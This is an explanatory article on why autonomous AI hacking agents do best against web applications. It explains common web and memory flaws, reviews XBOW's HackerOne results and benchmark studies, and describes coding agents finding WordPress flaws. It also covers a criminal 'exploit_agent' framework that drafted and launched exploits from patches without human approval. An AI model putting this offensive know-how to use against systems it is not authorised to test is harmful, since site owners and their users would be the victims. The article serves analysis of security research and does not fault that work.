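# Why web application vulnerabilities are the strongest area for autonomous hacking systems

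## Web application flaws and the systems that hunt them

An autonomous hacking system, or agent, is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and finds and exploits security flaws without step-by-step human direction. When companies have used these systems against real targets, most of the successes have come against web applications, the programs behind online shops, webmail and banking sites. There are four main explanations, and all could be partly true. Language models are good at writing web software, so they may be good at breaking it. Their training data may cover web flaws more than other kinds. Websites respond to attacks within seconds, and a program can often check whether an attack worked. Finally, web applications' lead may reflect opportunity more than ability, because organisations mostly invite outsiders to test websites. It is unclear how much of that lead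 remains, since AI systems now find many memory flaws in browsers and operating systems.

### How a web application works

A web application runs on a server, a computer its owner controls, and people use it through a browser. When a user clicks a link or submits a form, the browser sends the server a request. The request is a few lines of text containing the address of the page, anything the user typed, and usually a cookie, a short string that ties the request to a logged-in account. *Client-server overview* on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, shows the request a browser sends for an ordinary search.

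The server then runs the owner's code. Most pages need data from a database, such as a price or an order, which the code requests by writing a command in a query language, usually SQL. The database returns the matching records, the code builds them into a page, and the server sends the page back as more text. The browser draws the page and runs any scripts in it.

Visitors can use a web application in ways its owner did not intend. They can write a request by hand, change a number in it, skip a step or send the same request fifty times. The application's safety therefore depends on the checks in its server code, and most web flaws are checks that are missing or badly written. Language models can read and write requests and responses directly because both are text.

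### Three flaws in one shop

Suppose an online teapot shop has an injection flaw in its search box, meaning that the program treats a user's input as code or as a command. The programmer wrote most of a database command and had the server paste in whatever the visitor types as the search term. This works as planned for "blue teapot". But the query language uses punctuation to mark where a search term ends, and a visitor can type that punctuation too. Whatever follows it becomes part of the command, and the database might return the list of customers instead of a list of teapots. MITRE, the non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, similarly defines SQL injection as input being interpreted as SQL instead of ordinary data.

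Programmers have long had a way to prevent SQL injection. CISA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a joint alert from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, points out that the database MySQL introduced prepared statements in 2004. With a prepared statement, the database first receives the command with a placeholder for the visitor's input. It parses the command before the input arrives, so the input can't change what the command does. Programmers still forget to use prepared statements. The two agencies wrote the alert after attackers had used an SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product against thousands of organisations.

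Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an injection flaw that affects other users instead of the database. If the teapot shop displays reviews exactly as customers typed them, someone can submit a script as a review, and every later visitor's browser will run it as though it came from the shop.

The order page has a different problem, an access-control flaw, which lets a user see or do what only someone else should. A customer changes the order number in the page's address and gets a stranger's name, address and purchases, because the server checked that the visitor had logged in but not whose order it was. MITRE's *CWE-639* gives a nearly identical case with invoices. Its sample code keeps user input separate from the database command, which prevents injection, but it still displays any invoice to anyone who requests it. The site's menu lists only the customer's own invoices, but an attacker can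 bypass the menu and request other invoices directly.

This kind of flaw has no equivalent of the prepared statement. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre, explains that each case is unique and that a simple library or security function cannot deal with it. Someone has to decide who may see each page and each record. In 2019, one such flaw at a US financial company exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. These flaws are also hard to test for, because a stranger's order page looks like any other order page and produces no error. CISA recommends testing with accounts at several levels of privilege and cautions that some automated scanners cannot detect these flaws.

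In a logic flaw, each step works as coded, but the sequence permits something the owner never intended. For example, an online shop's software might check that a discount code is valid, subtract ten per cent and save the new total. A customer who enters the code again gets another ten per cent off, because nobody wrote the rule that a discount applies once. MITRE's *CWE-837* covers this omission. Its real examples include a polling program that accepted repeat votes and a library system that let one reader check out the same e-book several times.

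Singh's *How a Business Logic Vulnerability Led to Unlimited Discount Redemption* describes such a flaw at a large company, the payments processor Stripe. A customer with an offer of $20,000 in fee-free transactions sent the request to accept it 30 times in quick succession. Every request succeeded, giving him $600,000 in fee-free transactions, which would have cost Stripe about $18,000 at its fee of about 3%. Stripe added a check, but the customer showed that he could still redeem the offer more than once through a race condition, in which requests arrive so close together that several pass the check before the system records the first. Stripe then made a second fix, which held.

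Logic flaws are hard to find automatically because the attacker uses the application's functions legitimately. MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* entry on business logic errors notes that they often involve no clear error in the code, and that a tester may need to know the rules of the business to tell a flaw from normal behaviour. *Testing for business logic*, an older guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, says that scanners cannot detect these flaws and that finding them takes a tester's skill and creativity. The guide was describing conventional scanners, so it does not settle how well a language model would do, since a model can at least guess at business rules such as a limit of one use per discount.

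These kinds of flaw overlap more than the teapot shop example suggests. MITRE also classifies the order-number flaw as a business logic error, whereas Singh treats access control as separate and more technical, so statistics by kind depend partly on who classified the flaws. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from over 2.8 million applications, ranks broken access control first and injection fifth. Within injection, it describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low in impact, and SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact. OWASP acknowledges that its data largely cover what the industry can test for automatically, so flaws like the repeated discount are probably more common than the data suggest.

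### Memory corruption in compiled programs

Most web applications are written in languages such as PHP, Python or Java, which manage memory automatically. Browsers and operating systems are written largely in C and C++, where the programmer has to manage memory and the compiled program has few safeguards against memory errors.

Suppose the teapot shop passes uploaded photographs to a small image-resizing program written in C. The program copies each photograph into a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, without checking the photograph's length. A file that is too long overwrites the memory next to the buffer. This is a memory-corruption flaw, which lets input overwrite or misuse the program's memory. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows lists corrupted data, exposure of sensitive data, crashes and unauthorised code execution as possible results. The alert adds that memory-safe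 languages prevent this whole family of flaws, although a program in such a language can still call an older library that has them.

Crashing the image program is easy, but taking control of it is much harder. Memory near the buffer may hold an address that determines which instruction the processor runs next, and an attacker who overwrites that address can send the processor elsewhere. To do this, the attacker has to know how far the address is from the buffer and where in memory some useful piece of code begins. If either figure is slightly wrong, the processor jumps to a meaningless place and the program usually crashes.

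Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes it hard for an attacker to predict memory addresses. Each time a program starts, the operating system puts its main parts at randomly chosen positions, so an address from one run is unlikely to work in the next. If there are 2^N possible positions, a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−N, and k guesses, each against a fresh layout, succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^k. With N = 19, a realistic figure for the shared libraries on some Linux systems, there are 524,288 positions, and an attacker would need about 363,000 guesses for an even chance. Nearly every guess would crash the program, which its owner might notice. Attackers therefore tend to look for a second flaw that leaks an address from the running program, and use it to calculate the other addresses they need.

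CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts memory flaws with web flaws. An exploit, meaning a sequence of inputs that turns a flaw into an effect the attacker wants, may take only a few lines for a simple web flaw. Applications in higher-level languages also tend to handle failure gracefully, so a failed attempt produces an error message and the attacker can try again. An exploit for a memory flaw in a browser may have to arrange the program's memory beforehand and tidy up afterwards to keep the browser running. ASLR, which randomises where a program's data and code sit in memory, also does not appear in the flawed code, so a model that only reads the source cannot tell where anything will be and may have to run the program and inspect it.

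CSET also judged that the best models of the time could not write complex memory exploits in a single attempt without worked examples. That judgment is now out of date. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) cites ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, a browser's script engine and the Linux kernel. Leading models exploited a non-trivial share of them even with ASLR switched on. Memory exploits still take extra work, but by 2026 that no longer prevented agents from writing them.

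### How an autonomous hacking system works

A language model on its own only produces text. In PentestGPT, an early system from 2023, the model suggested commands, and a human operator typed them in and copied the results back. Tool access, feedback from the target, and memory that persists between steps turned such models into agents, according to He et al.

In a run against the teapot shop, a person might give the agent the shop's address, two customer accounts and limits on what it may touch. The agent begins with reconnaissance, which means mapping the target's pages, inputs and software before exploiting anything. The model then proposes an action, such as requesting the second customer's order page while logged in as the first. An ordinary program wrapped around the model passes the proposal to a tool, which sends the request. The wrapper adds the shop's text response to a record of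 the session, and the model receives that record and proposes the next action. If the shop refused the request, the model may try another page. If the order appeared, it may repeat the request to confirm the result. The cycle continues until the model reports a flaw or the budget runs out.

Models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, so many systems pass each claim to a validator, which checks whether the exploit worked. The validator is usually ordinary code rather than another language model. For the order page, the builders could put a secret word in the second customer's order and have the validator look for it in what the first customer received.

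The agent's method also depends on whether it has the shop's source code. In white-box testing it does, and it might spot the faulty search command by reading the code. In black-box testing it must infer the flaw from how responses change as it varies its input.

On long jobs, the running record grows until the model's reasoning deteriorates, according to He and colleagues. From 2024, developers responded by dividing the work among several agents under a coordinator, with one agent for reconnaissance, for example, and another for exploitation. More recently, developers have also trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a program verifies that an attack succeeded. Research on these systems has grown quickly. Of the 81 papers in the survey, 2 date from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

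### What counts as a success

Most figures on what agents can do come from capture-the-flag challenges, penetration tests and bug bounties, and success in one can mean something quite different from success in another.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is an exercise in which breaking into a prepared target reveals a secret string, the flag. An organiser could hide a flag in the teapot shop's customer table, where only a working injection would reach it. Scoring is usually all or nothing, so an agent that carries out the whole attack but fails to submit the flag gets zero, as does one that never got past the front page. A few newer tests give partial credit. He et al. suspect that CTF scores overstate agents' abilities, because the organiser has already picked the target, nobody is defending it, and solutions to old challenges circulate online. In one comparison of the same agent on stored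 challenges and in live competitions, the agent had recalled a flag from its training data in 71 cases. Excluding those cases lowered its average success rate by 29%.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The testers start with reconnaissance and scanning, then move to exploitation. They then try to gain higher privileges and reach other machines on the network, and finally they write a report. Success is harder to count here, because the product is the report, and a short one may only mean that the owner built the system well. Testers leave anything outside the authorised scope untested, and CISA tells organisations to ask their lawyers which systems that scope may include.

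In a bug bounty, an organisation pays or credits outsiders for reporting flaws in the systems it lists. The Stripe case was a bug bounty in which the customer reported the flaw, tested both repairs and received $5,000. A report counts as a success if the organisation accepts it. An accepted report is stronger evidence than a flag in one respect, since nobody planted the flaw and the owner has little reason to pay for a false alarm. But the totals depend heavily on which systems organisations list and what they choose to reward. Business logic errors make up 2% of the flaws reported through HackerOne, the bounty platform where Singh works. Among cryptocurrency and blockchain organisations the share is 10%, and those organisations spend 45% of their bounty money on these errors, so a ranking of hunters by number of reports could differ greatly from a ranking by earnings.

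## What autonomous systems have found so far

The fullest public record comes from XBOW, a company whose agent of the same name tests web applications. In 2025 the agent reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking of bug hunters, the first AI system to do so. The company had a strong incentive to present the result favorably, but it also published enough figures for outsiders to check its summary.

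### The 104 exercises of 2024

Before trying its agent on real websites, XBOW had penetration-testing firms write 104 new web exercises, each with a flag to capture. Because the exercises were new, their solutions could not have been in any model's training data. Five professional testers, ranging from a junior to a principal with over 20 years of experience, then had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, by XBOW's founder (de Moor, 2024), reports that the agent and the principal tester each solved 85%, while the next best tester solved 59%. The five testers together solved 87.5%, about three exercises more than the agent.

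The agent finished the 104 exercises in 28 minutes, while a person had 40 hours. This comparison somewhat favors the agent, because software can attempt many exercises at once and 40 hours gives a person only about 23 minutes per exercise. The principal tester did best on the hardest exercises, and the agent did best on the easy and medium ones, which de Moor thought were closer to most flaws in real software. All the exercises involved web flaws, so the test could show that the agent was good at finding them, but not that it was better at them than at other kinds.

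### The 2025 run on HackerOne

XBOW next tried the agent on open-source web applications, with access to their code, and the agent found flaws that nobody had reported. Outsiders then asked how it would do against live systems without the code, so the company entered it in public and private bounty programmes on HackerOne.

According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the agent found every flaw without human help, but the company's security staff reviewed each report before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it. The results therefore include only findings that passed human review, and XBOW did not publish how many were rejected. The agent's own false-alarm rate could be higher than the public figures suggest.

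XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. By the time of its post in mid-2025, they had reached these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it |
| New | 33 | The programme had not yet assessed the report |
| Pending | 125 | The owner was still reviewing the report |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw |
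| Informative | 209 | The owner noted the report but saw no need to act on it |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or out of scope; XBOW withdrew most of these itself |

These add up to 1,044 reports, slightly fewer than XBOW's total. Programme owners had accepted 433 of them, or 41%, and had yet to decide on another 158. Of the 886 with a final or provisional verdict, owners had accepted 49%. These figures contradict XBOW's claim in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue.

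The claim is easier to defend if "real" only means that the flaw existed. A duplicate is usually a genuine flaw that someone else reported first, and counting duplicates raises the share from 49% to 72%. XBOW explained that many of the informative reports broke a programme's rules, which might, for example, exclude flaws in another company's product. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW made a similar argument in an online discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, writing that every report came with an executable proof of the flaw. Such a proof is good evidence that an exploit has some effect, but the owner still has to judge whether the effect matters.

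Acceptance rates also varied widely between programmes. One participant in the discussion counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney, but only 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Another pointed out that AT&T's programme covers fewer sites and excludes more kinds of report, so the gap may reflect the rules more than the quality of the agent's work.

XBOW still seems to have done better than the average bug hunter. In April 2026 HackerOne said that about 25% of submissions were confirmed as exploitable and that the rate was steady. XBOW's 41% is well above that, even with undecided reports counted as failures, although the measures differ because an owner can accept a report without confirming an exploit.

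XBOW also reported severity ratings for its submissions over one 90-day period. Programme owners classed 54 as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low, so a third were critical or high. Even if every accepted, undecided and unaccounted-for report had a rating, at least roughly 280 of these 885 rated reports must have ended up as duplicates, informative or not applicable. The 54 critical ratings may therefore include reports that were not accepted or flaws that someone else had reported first.

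### What first place measures

HackerOne ranks bug hunters by the points their reports earn in a given period. XBOW led the US ranking in June 2025, and in August Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had come first worldwide for the second quarter.

Such a ranking rewards volume, so a hunter who reports hundreds of medium flaws can overtake one who spends three months on a single difficult one. XBOW's agent could scan thousands of web applications at the same time. Money counts for little in the ranking, and most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally pay nothing. A participant in the discussion on frontpage argued that many HackerOne programmes pay too little to attract the best hunters, and that first place did not make XBOW the best bug hunter in the country. The participant still thought the result important, because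 websites have many easy flaws and too few skilled people want to spend time on them.

The ranking also leaves out the flaws a hunter missed and the cost of finding the others. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits XBOW with 285 vulnerabilities, far fewer than the company reports, perhaps because the university counted on a different date or excluded some categories of report.

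XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking soon afterwards. Waisman wrote that the company had answered the question of whether an AI could match human hackers, and would now focus on testing customers' software before release. XBOW has therefore not repeated the experiment at full scale with the much stronger models of 2026.

### The flaws XBOW named

XBOW listed nine classes of flaw and added that there were more. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are the two injection flaws in the teapot shop. Three other classes also arise when a server trusts something a visitor supplied:

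- In path traversal, a visitor asks for a picture but writes the file name so that it leads out of the picture folder and into the server's private files.
- In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the visitor gets the server to fetch something from an address of the visitor's choosing, which may belong to an internal machine that outsiders cannot reach.
- In an XML external entity (XXE) flaw, the visitor submits a document in the XML format that contains a reference to a private file, and the server follows the reference.

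Many sites store copies of pages to save work. In cache poisoning, an attacker sends a request that makes the site store a harmful version of a page, which later visitors receive. The remaining three classes are better described as results than as causes. Several kinds of flaw can lead to remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands on the server. Information disclosure means that the site reveals something private, and secret exposure is the type of disclosure that reveals a password or an access key.

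Access-control flaws and logic flaws do not appear on the list, which is a large gap because broken access control tops OWASP's ranking. The agent may still have found some, since a case like the teapot shop's order page could be listed as information disclosure. Dolan-Gavitt also mentioned a flaw closely related to access control that the agent had found earlier in Scoold, an open-source question-and-answer program. The agent got past the login check and could read the server's configuration, including its keys.

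A simpler possible reason for the gap is that the agent did not look for the other classes of flaw, since XBOW wrote that it focused on specific ones during the run. The company gave no count for each class. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that there were "a lot of XSS", which he said was because cross-site scripting is so common.

The run is evidence that by mid-2025 an agent with human reviewers could find large numbers of injection and related input-handling flaws on live websites. This is narrower than the common summary that agents are good at web vulnerabilities. The run doesn't show how the agent would have done on the order page or the repeated discount.

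### Results since the HackerOne run

XBOW's later figures come mostly from a private test. The company runs its agent on versions of open-source applications with known flaws and counts how many of the flaws the agent misses. Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that the agent missed 40% with OpenAI's GPT-5, 18% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. The agent topped the US ranking before GPT-5 came out, so its HackerOne results came from an earlier generation of models.

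In May 2026 XBOW published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. The agent got credit only if it produced a validated exploit within 80 actions, such as running one script. Both sets of results show fast progress on web flaws, but they concern flaws that somebody had already found, so the agent could do worse on flaws nobody has found yet.

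Rival companies have also reported successes. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, Hacktron used Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI. Hacktron compromised employee accounts and reached an internal code repository. The $6,500 bounty looks small for that level of access, which is another reason to be careful about using bounty money to measure skill.

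Hacktron's *Security research & insights* also describes an attack on Metabase Cloud, a hosted service for analysing company data. Hacktron got around an input filter, gained remote code execution, and then found mistakes in the cloud set-up that would have let it compromise every customer. It has also competed on price, running a $350 test on an application that the security firm Doyensec had used to assess XBOW and another rival, Aikido, whose tests cost $4,000. Hacktron had an obvious interest in the result of that comparison.

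It is often hard to tell how autonomous these successes were. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors consistently got the best results by pairing the new models with experienced researchers, who guided the work and separated exploitable flaws from noise. XBOW's exploit of the Chrome browser in August 2026 was also a joint effort. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), agents searched the code and drafted the exploit, while people chose the targets and decided which pieces to combine.

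The Chrome exploit relied on memory flaws, and by then AI was finding flaws in many other kinds of software. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws with Claude, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than a hundred times the number of reports XBOW submitted to HackerOne.

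### AI reports on bounty platforms

XBOW was an unusual participant in 2025, but a year later AI-assisted reports were coming from many sources. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of AI-driven volume at HackerOne to February 2026 and calls January the "human-only submission era". That label is not quite accurate, because XBOW had already submitted a thousand reports, but the number of reports did rise sharply. In the third quarter of 2026 HackerOne received more reports than in any earlier quarter, 130% more than a year before and 22% more than in the second quarter.

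Many of these reports are of little use. HackerOne now uses its own agents to handle clear-cut spam, duplicates and reports that need no action, and they process close to half of all incoming reports. Lee wrote that the surge affected public programmes more than private ones, since anyone with a tool can submit to them. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty scheme into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

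The number of genuine flaws rose as well. In April, HackerOne reported a steady 25% confirmation rate, while submissions had grown by 76% in a year, which implies that confirmed flaws had grown by about as much. The share rated critical or high had risen to 32%, from the usual 26–28%. HackerOne's yearly study (2026), which drew on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties, found that the backlog of valid but unresolved reports had grown by 131% in two years.

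In that study, HackerOne found that valid "AI vulnerability reports" had grown by 222% in two years. These are reports of flaws in AI systems, such as a chatbot revealing its hidden instructions. The 210% rise that HackerOne (2025) announced the year before concerned the same kind of flaw. Neither figure measures how many flaws AI found.

The platform's totals also count agents working alone together with people who used a chatbot to draft a report, and they do not separate web applications from other targets. Reports of flaws in source code tripled in a year. Lee noted that programmes listing open-source code had received an especially large number of submissions, partly because several hunters were running AI scanners over the same code. Some of the growth may therefore have little to do with attacking live websites.

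In Zorz's (2026) interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Kara Sprague described AI as good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business operates, as with a refund process that someone can abuse. In HackerOne's survey of 408 researchers, 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. This fits the gap in XBOW's list, but HackerOne sells access to human hackers, and its survey shows what researchers are working on more than what agents can do.

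### An attacker's agent

Criminals do not have to follow a bounty programme's rules, so their choice of targets is useful evidence. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw still unknown to the software's maker) that criminals had developed with AI. It let an attacker bypass two-factor login in an open-source system administration tool. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* identifies the flaw as a logic flaw, in which the program relied on a built-in assumption about whom to trust. This is one clear case of AI helping to find a kind of flaw missing from XBOW's list.

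By November Google had found an attacker who had automated the whole process. Google's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* describes a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. It connected several agents to a mix of commercial and locally run language models. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. The difference pointed to the flaw that the patch had fixed. The framework then drafted an exploit and ran it without human approval for either step.

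These were one-day flaws, which the software's maker has already disclosed and fixed but which remain on sites that have not installed the patch. Google's analysts suggested that one-day flaws may be more efficient for attackers to pursue than zero-days, because a model has only a limited amount of changed code to examine. Finding a flaw this way is easier than what XBOW's agent did on HackerOne, where it had no patch to narrow the search.

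The victims' data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the configuration file were in Russian, and one described the set-up as a pilot. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells (hidden pages that give an attacker continuing control of a site) and removing webshells left by rival attackers. The operator may have stolen some of the data on the server with those scripts rather than with the agent's exploits.

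Other attackers have adopted open-source frameworks built for penetration testing. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and adjust to a target's responses, but Markovic notes that they are noisy and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

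Unlike the operators of the other systems, exploit_agent's operator was free to attack any software, and chose web applications. This is weak evidence against the idea that autonomous systems succeed on web applications only because organisations offer them as targets to bug hunters. But one operator is a small sample, and popular web applications would attract an attacker anyway, since their code is often public and a single exploit may work on thousands of sites.

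## The case for web development skill

Attacking a web application involves much of the same work as building one. Developers and attackers both read server code, send requests and work out why a response differed from what they expected. Language models have become very good at web development, so they may have learned much of web hacking without anyone setting out to teach it.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) argues that a tester can treat many steps of a web penetration test as "programming tasks". Anthropic made a broader claim in April 2026, writing that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack and that the model's hacking abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Koyalwar, *Watching Agents Work*).

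### The same tasks from both sides

Most developers build on a web framework, which keeps a list of routes. A route links an address, such as the teapot shop's order page, to the function that handles requests to it. Developers new to the shop's code read this list to learn what the application does, and an attacker with the source code can use it to learn which functions a stranger can reach and which of those lack a login check.

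Many applications also have an API, a set of addresses meant for other programs. Its documentation lists the fields that each request may contain. A developer building a phone app for the shop follows the documentation closely. An attacker also follows it, because the server rejects malformed requests, but then changes one detail to see whether the server rejects the altered request.

Developers also write the code that issues and checks session cookies, or the signed tokens some sites use instead, and they test it with several accounts. An agent testing the order page with two customers' accounts does nearly the same thing, and has to keep each account's cookies separate.

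Dhakal and colleagues are most specific about the short scripts that tie these steps together. Sending a request takes a line or two of Python, trying many inputs takes a loop, and checking the responses takes a text search. A multi-step attack is a series of functions that each pass results to the next. A coding agent that writes a script, runs it, reads the output and revises the script is already doing what specialised hacking systems are designed to do.

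Debugging may be the web development skill closest to finding vulnerabilities. A developer who misplaces a quotation mark in a database command gets a syntax error and uses it to find the mistake. If an attacker types a quotation mark into a site's search box and gets the same error, they have probably found an injection flaw.

Ordinary web development skill is less useful for deciding where to look for vulnerabilities. A developer can maintain an online shop for years without wondering what happens when someone redeems a discount twice.

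### Coding agents on hacking exercises

Dhakal and colleagues tested the idea on Codex, OpenCode and Pi, three command-line coding agents that nobody had adapted for hacking. They gave each agent XBOW's 104 web hacking exercises with only the target's address, and planted new random flags so that a memorised flag would be useless. With GPT-5 as the model, Codex solved 70 exercises in each of two passes, while the other two agents solved between 46 and 58.

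The researchers then added security instructions to Codex, which did not help, so there is no sign that it lacked advice on how to hack. It solved 64 and 58 exercises with a detailed prompt, and 60 and 68 with a security prompt covering the whole system. Some of this gap could be chance, since 22 exercises switched between solved and unsolved across the two original passes.

Systems built for hacking still did somewhat better. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 76.9% with GPT-5, against an average of 67.3% for Codex. PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, against 79.8% for Codex. The comparison is rough because the researchers took the MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 scores from earlier publications instead of running those systems themselves, but it suggests that security-specific design adds five to ten percentage points to an ordinary coding agent's score.

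Bug hunters have also adopted coding agents. Thacker wrote in *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty* (2026) that anyone could now build a "hackbot" from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The Agentic Hacking Era* (2026), he reported that it had become his main way to hack. However, he thought the biggest reason was that Anthropic's 4.6 models understood hacking much better, which is not quite the same as being better at programming.

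In *How to use Codex for Bug Bounty research*, Pwnii (2026) gave Codex two practice labs without revealing the type of flaw in either. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex exploited a cross-site scripting flaw in under four minutes and gained administrator access in 74 seconds through a flaw in how the site handled signed login tokens.

### Two finds in WordPress

WordPress runs more than 500 million websites by most estimates, and security researchers have studied its code for years. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), Adam Kues (HashKitten) describes how he searched that code with GPT-5.6 Sol.

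Kues contributed the target and a carefully written prompt, adapted from one that OpenAI had used to prove a mathematical conjecture. He told the model that WordPress contained a flaw that would let a stranger run commands on the server, although he did not know of one. He asked for at least six hours of work by up to four agents, which were to pursue different ideas, abandon any that stalled, and check each other's findings. Kues removed the code's change history because he had found that models waste effort searching it for hints. He also ruled out unrealistic server settings and told the model to read the source code of the libraries that WordPress depends on.

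The model reported an SQL injection flaw that an attacker could reach without logging in. Kues doubted it, so he installed a fresh copy of WordPress on a remote server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to control of the server, and about four hours later the model had a method. The whole search took just over ten hours and used about $25 of his subscription. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) confirmed that the flaw was in WordPress's core and reported that attackers began exploiting it shortly after the announcement.

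The exploit fits the web development view well. It combined WordPress's handling of grouped requests, its temporary copies of posts, its embedded posts, its saved drafts of theme changes and the hooks that plugins use. An experienced WordPress developer would know these features, although few would know all of them in such detail. Kues needed the next day to understand what the model had done, and was certain that no researcher could have found and finished the exploit in ten hours without AI.

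But a prompt written for mathematics also worked on WordPress, which suggests general reasoning and persistence mattered too. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, emphasised persistence. Agents can keep testing unlikely combinations of distant parts of a program at very little extra cost, long after a person would have reported the first flaw and stopped.

The second case involved much less expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free models. Guided by Google's Gemini, he looked at WordPress plugins and chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor used on more than 40,000 sites. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's page tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change on the site. The organisation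 that received his report validated it within 24 hours.

Otto contributed time, a laptop and some judgment about targets. He wanted software that people used, but not something as heavily studied as Linux. Otherwise he followed instructions to install the plugin, open its folder in a code editor and search for a label that marks functions a browser can call. He didn't know what the label meant. The model also explained the token that WordPress uses to check that a request came from the intended page. These are routine steps in reviewing a plugin, and the models supplied the knowledge behind them. Since Otto carried out the steps himself, the case is better evidence of models' knowledge of web code than of what an agent can do alone.

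### Where agents got stuck

If web hacking is mostly web development, agents should fail when the development work gets hard. Liu, Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), though with models that are now old. They screened 20 agents on three flaws and chose the best three for a larger test. Two of these, OpenHands and SWE-agent, were software engineering agents. The third, CAI, was a security agent that came with many specialised hacking tools but used none of them.

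The larger test covered 80 published flaws of seven types, in applications written in six languages. An agent received the source code and a description of the flaw. It had to get the application running, find the faulty code and write a working exploit within one hour and a $5 budget. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5% of the flaws within three attempts.

Liu and colleagues also tested installation as a separate task. The counts below, for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, follow from the percentages they report:

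| Type of flaw | Flaws | Application running | Flaw reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Path traversal | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Server-side request forgery | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Remote code execution | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Prototype pollution, in which input alters a template that JavaScript objects share, occurred mostly in small libraries that were easy to install. SQL injection needs a working database, and the agent got only one of the 12 applications with that flaw running. The vulnerability types that look hardest to exploit were therefore mostly those in software that was hardest to install, and the lack of successful SQL injection exploits is poor evidence that agents could not exploit it.

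Logging in was the other obstacle. Liu and colleagues had barred the agents from using a browser, which made ordinary login pages awkward. On the 12 SQL injection flaws, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when they told it to log in by itself, and 8% when they gave it no login information. Newer agents can use browsers, but PentesterLab concluded from one hackbot project in July 2026 that most of the effort still went into work outside the model, such as authentication and choosing targets.

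Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, found a similar pattern in newer models. He ran general-purpose models against 54 web targets without source code and read the records of all 54 failed runs in the set he analysed. Only one failed because the agent did not find the flaw. In 46, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. One agent worked out the whole attack but did not encode an ampersand, a character that separates fields in a web form. Another read the correct server name and then sent requests to the wrong one 24 times.

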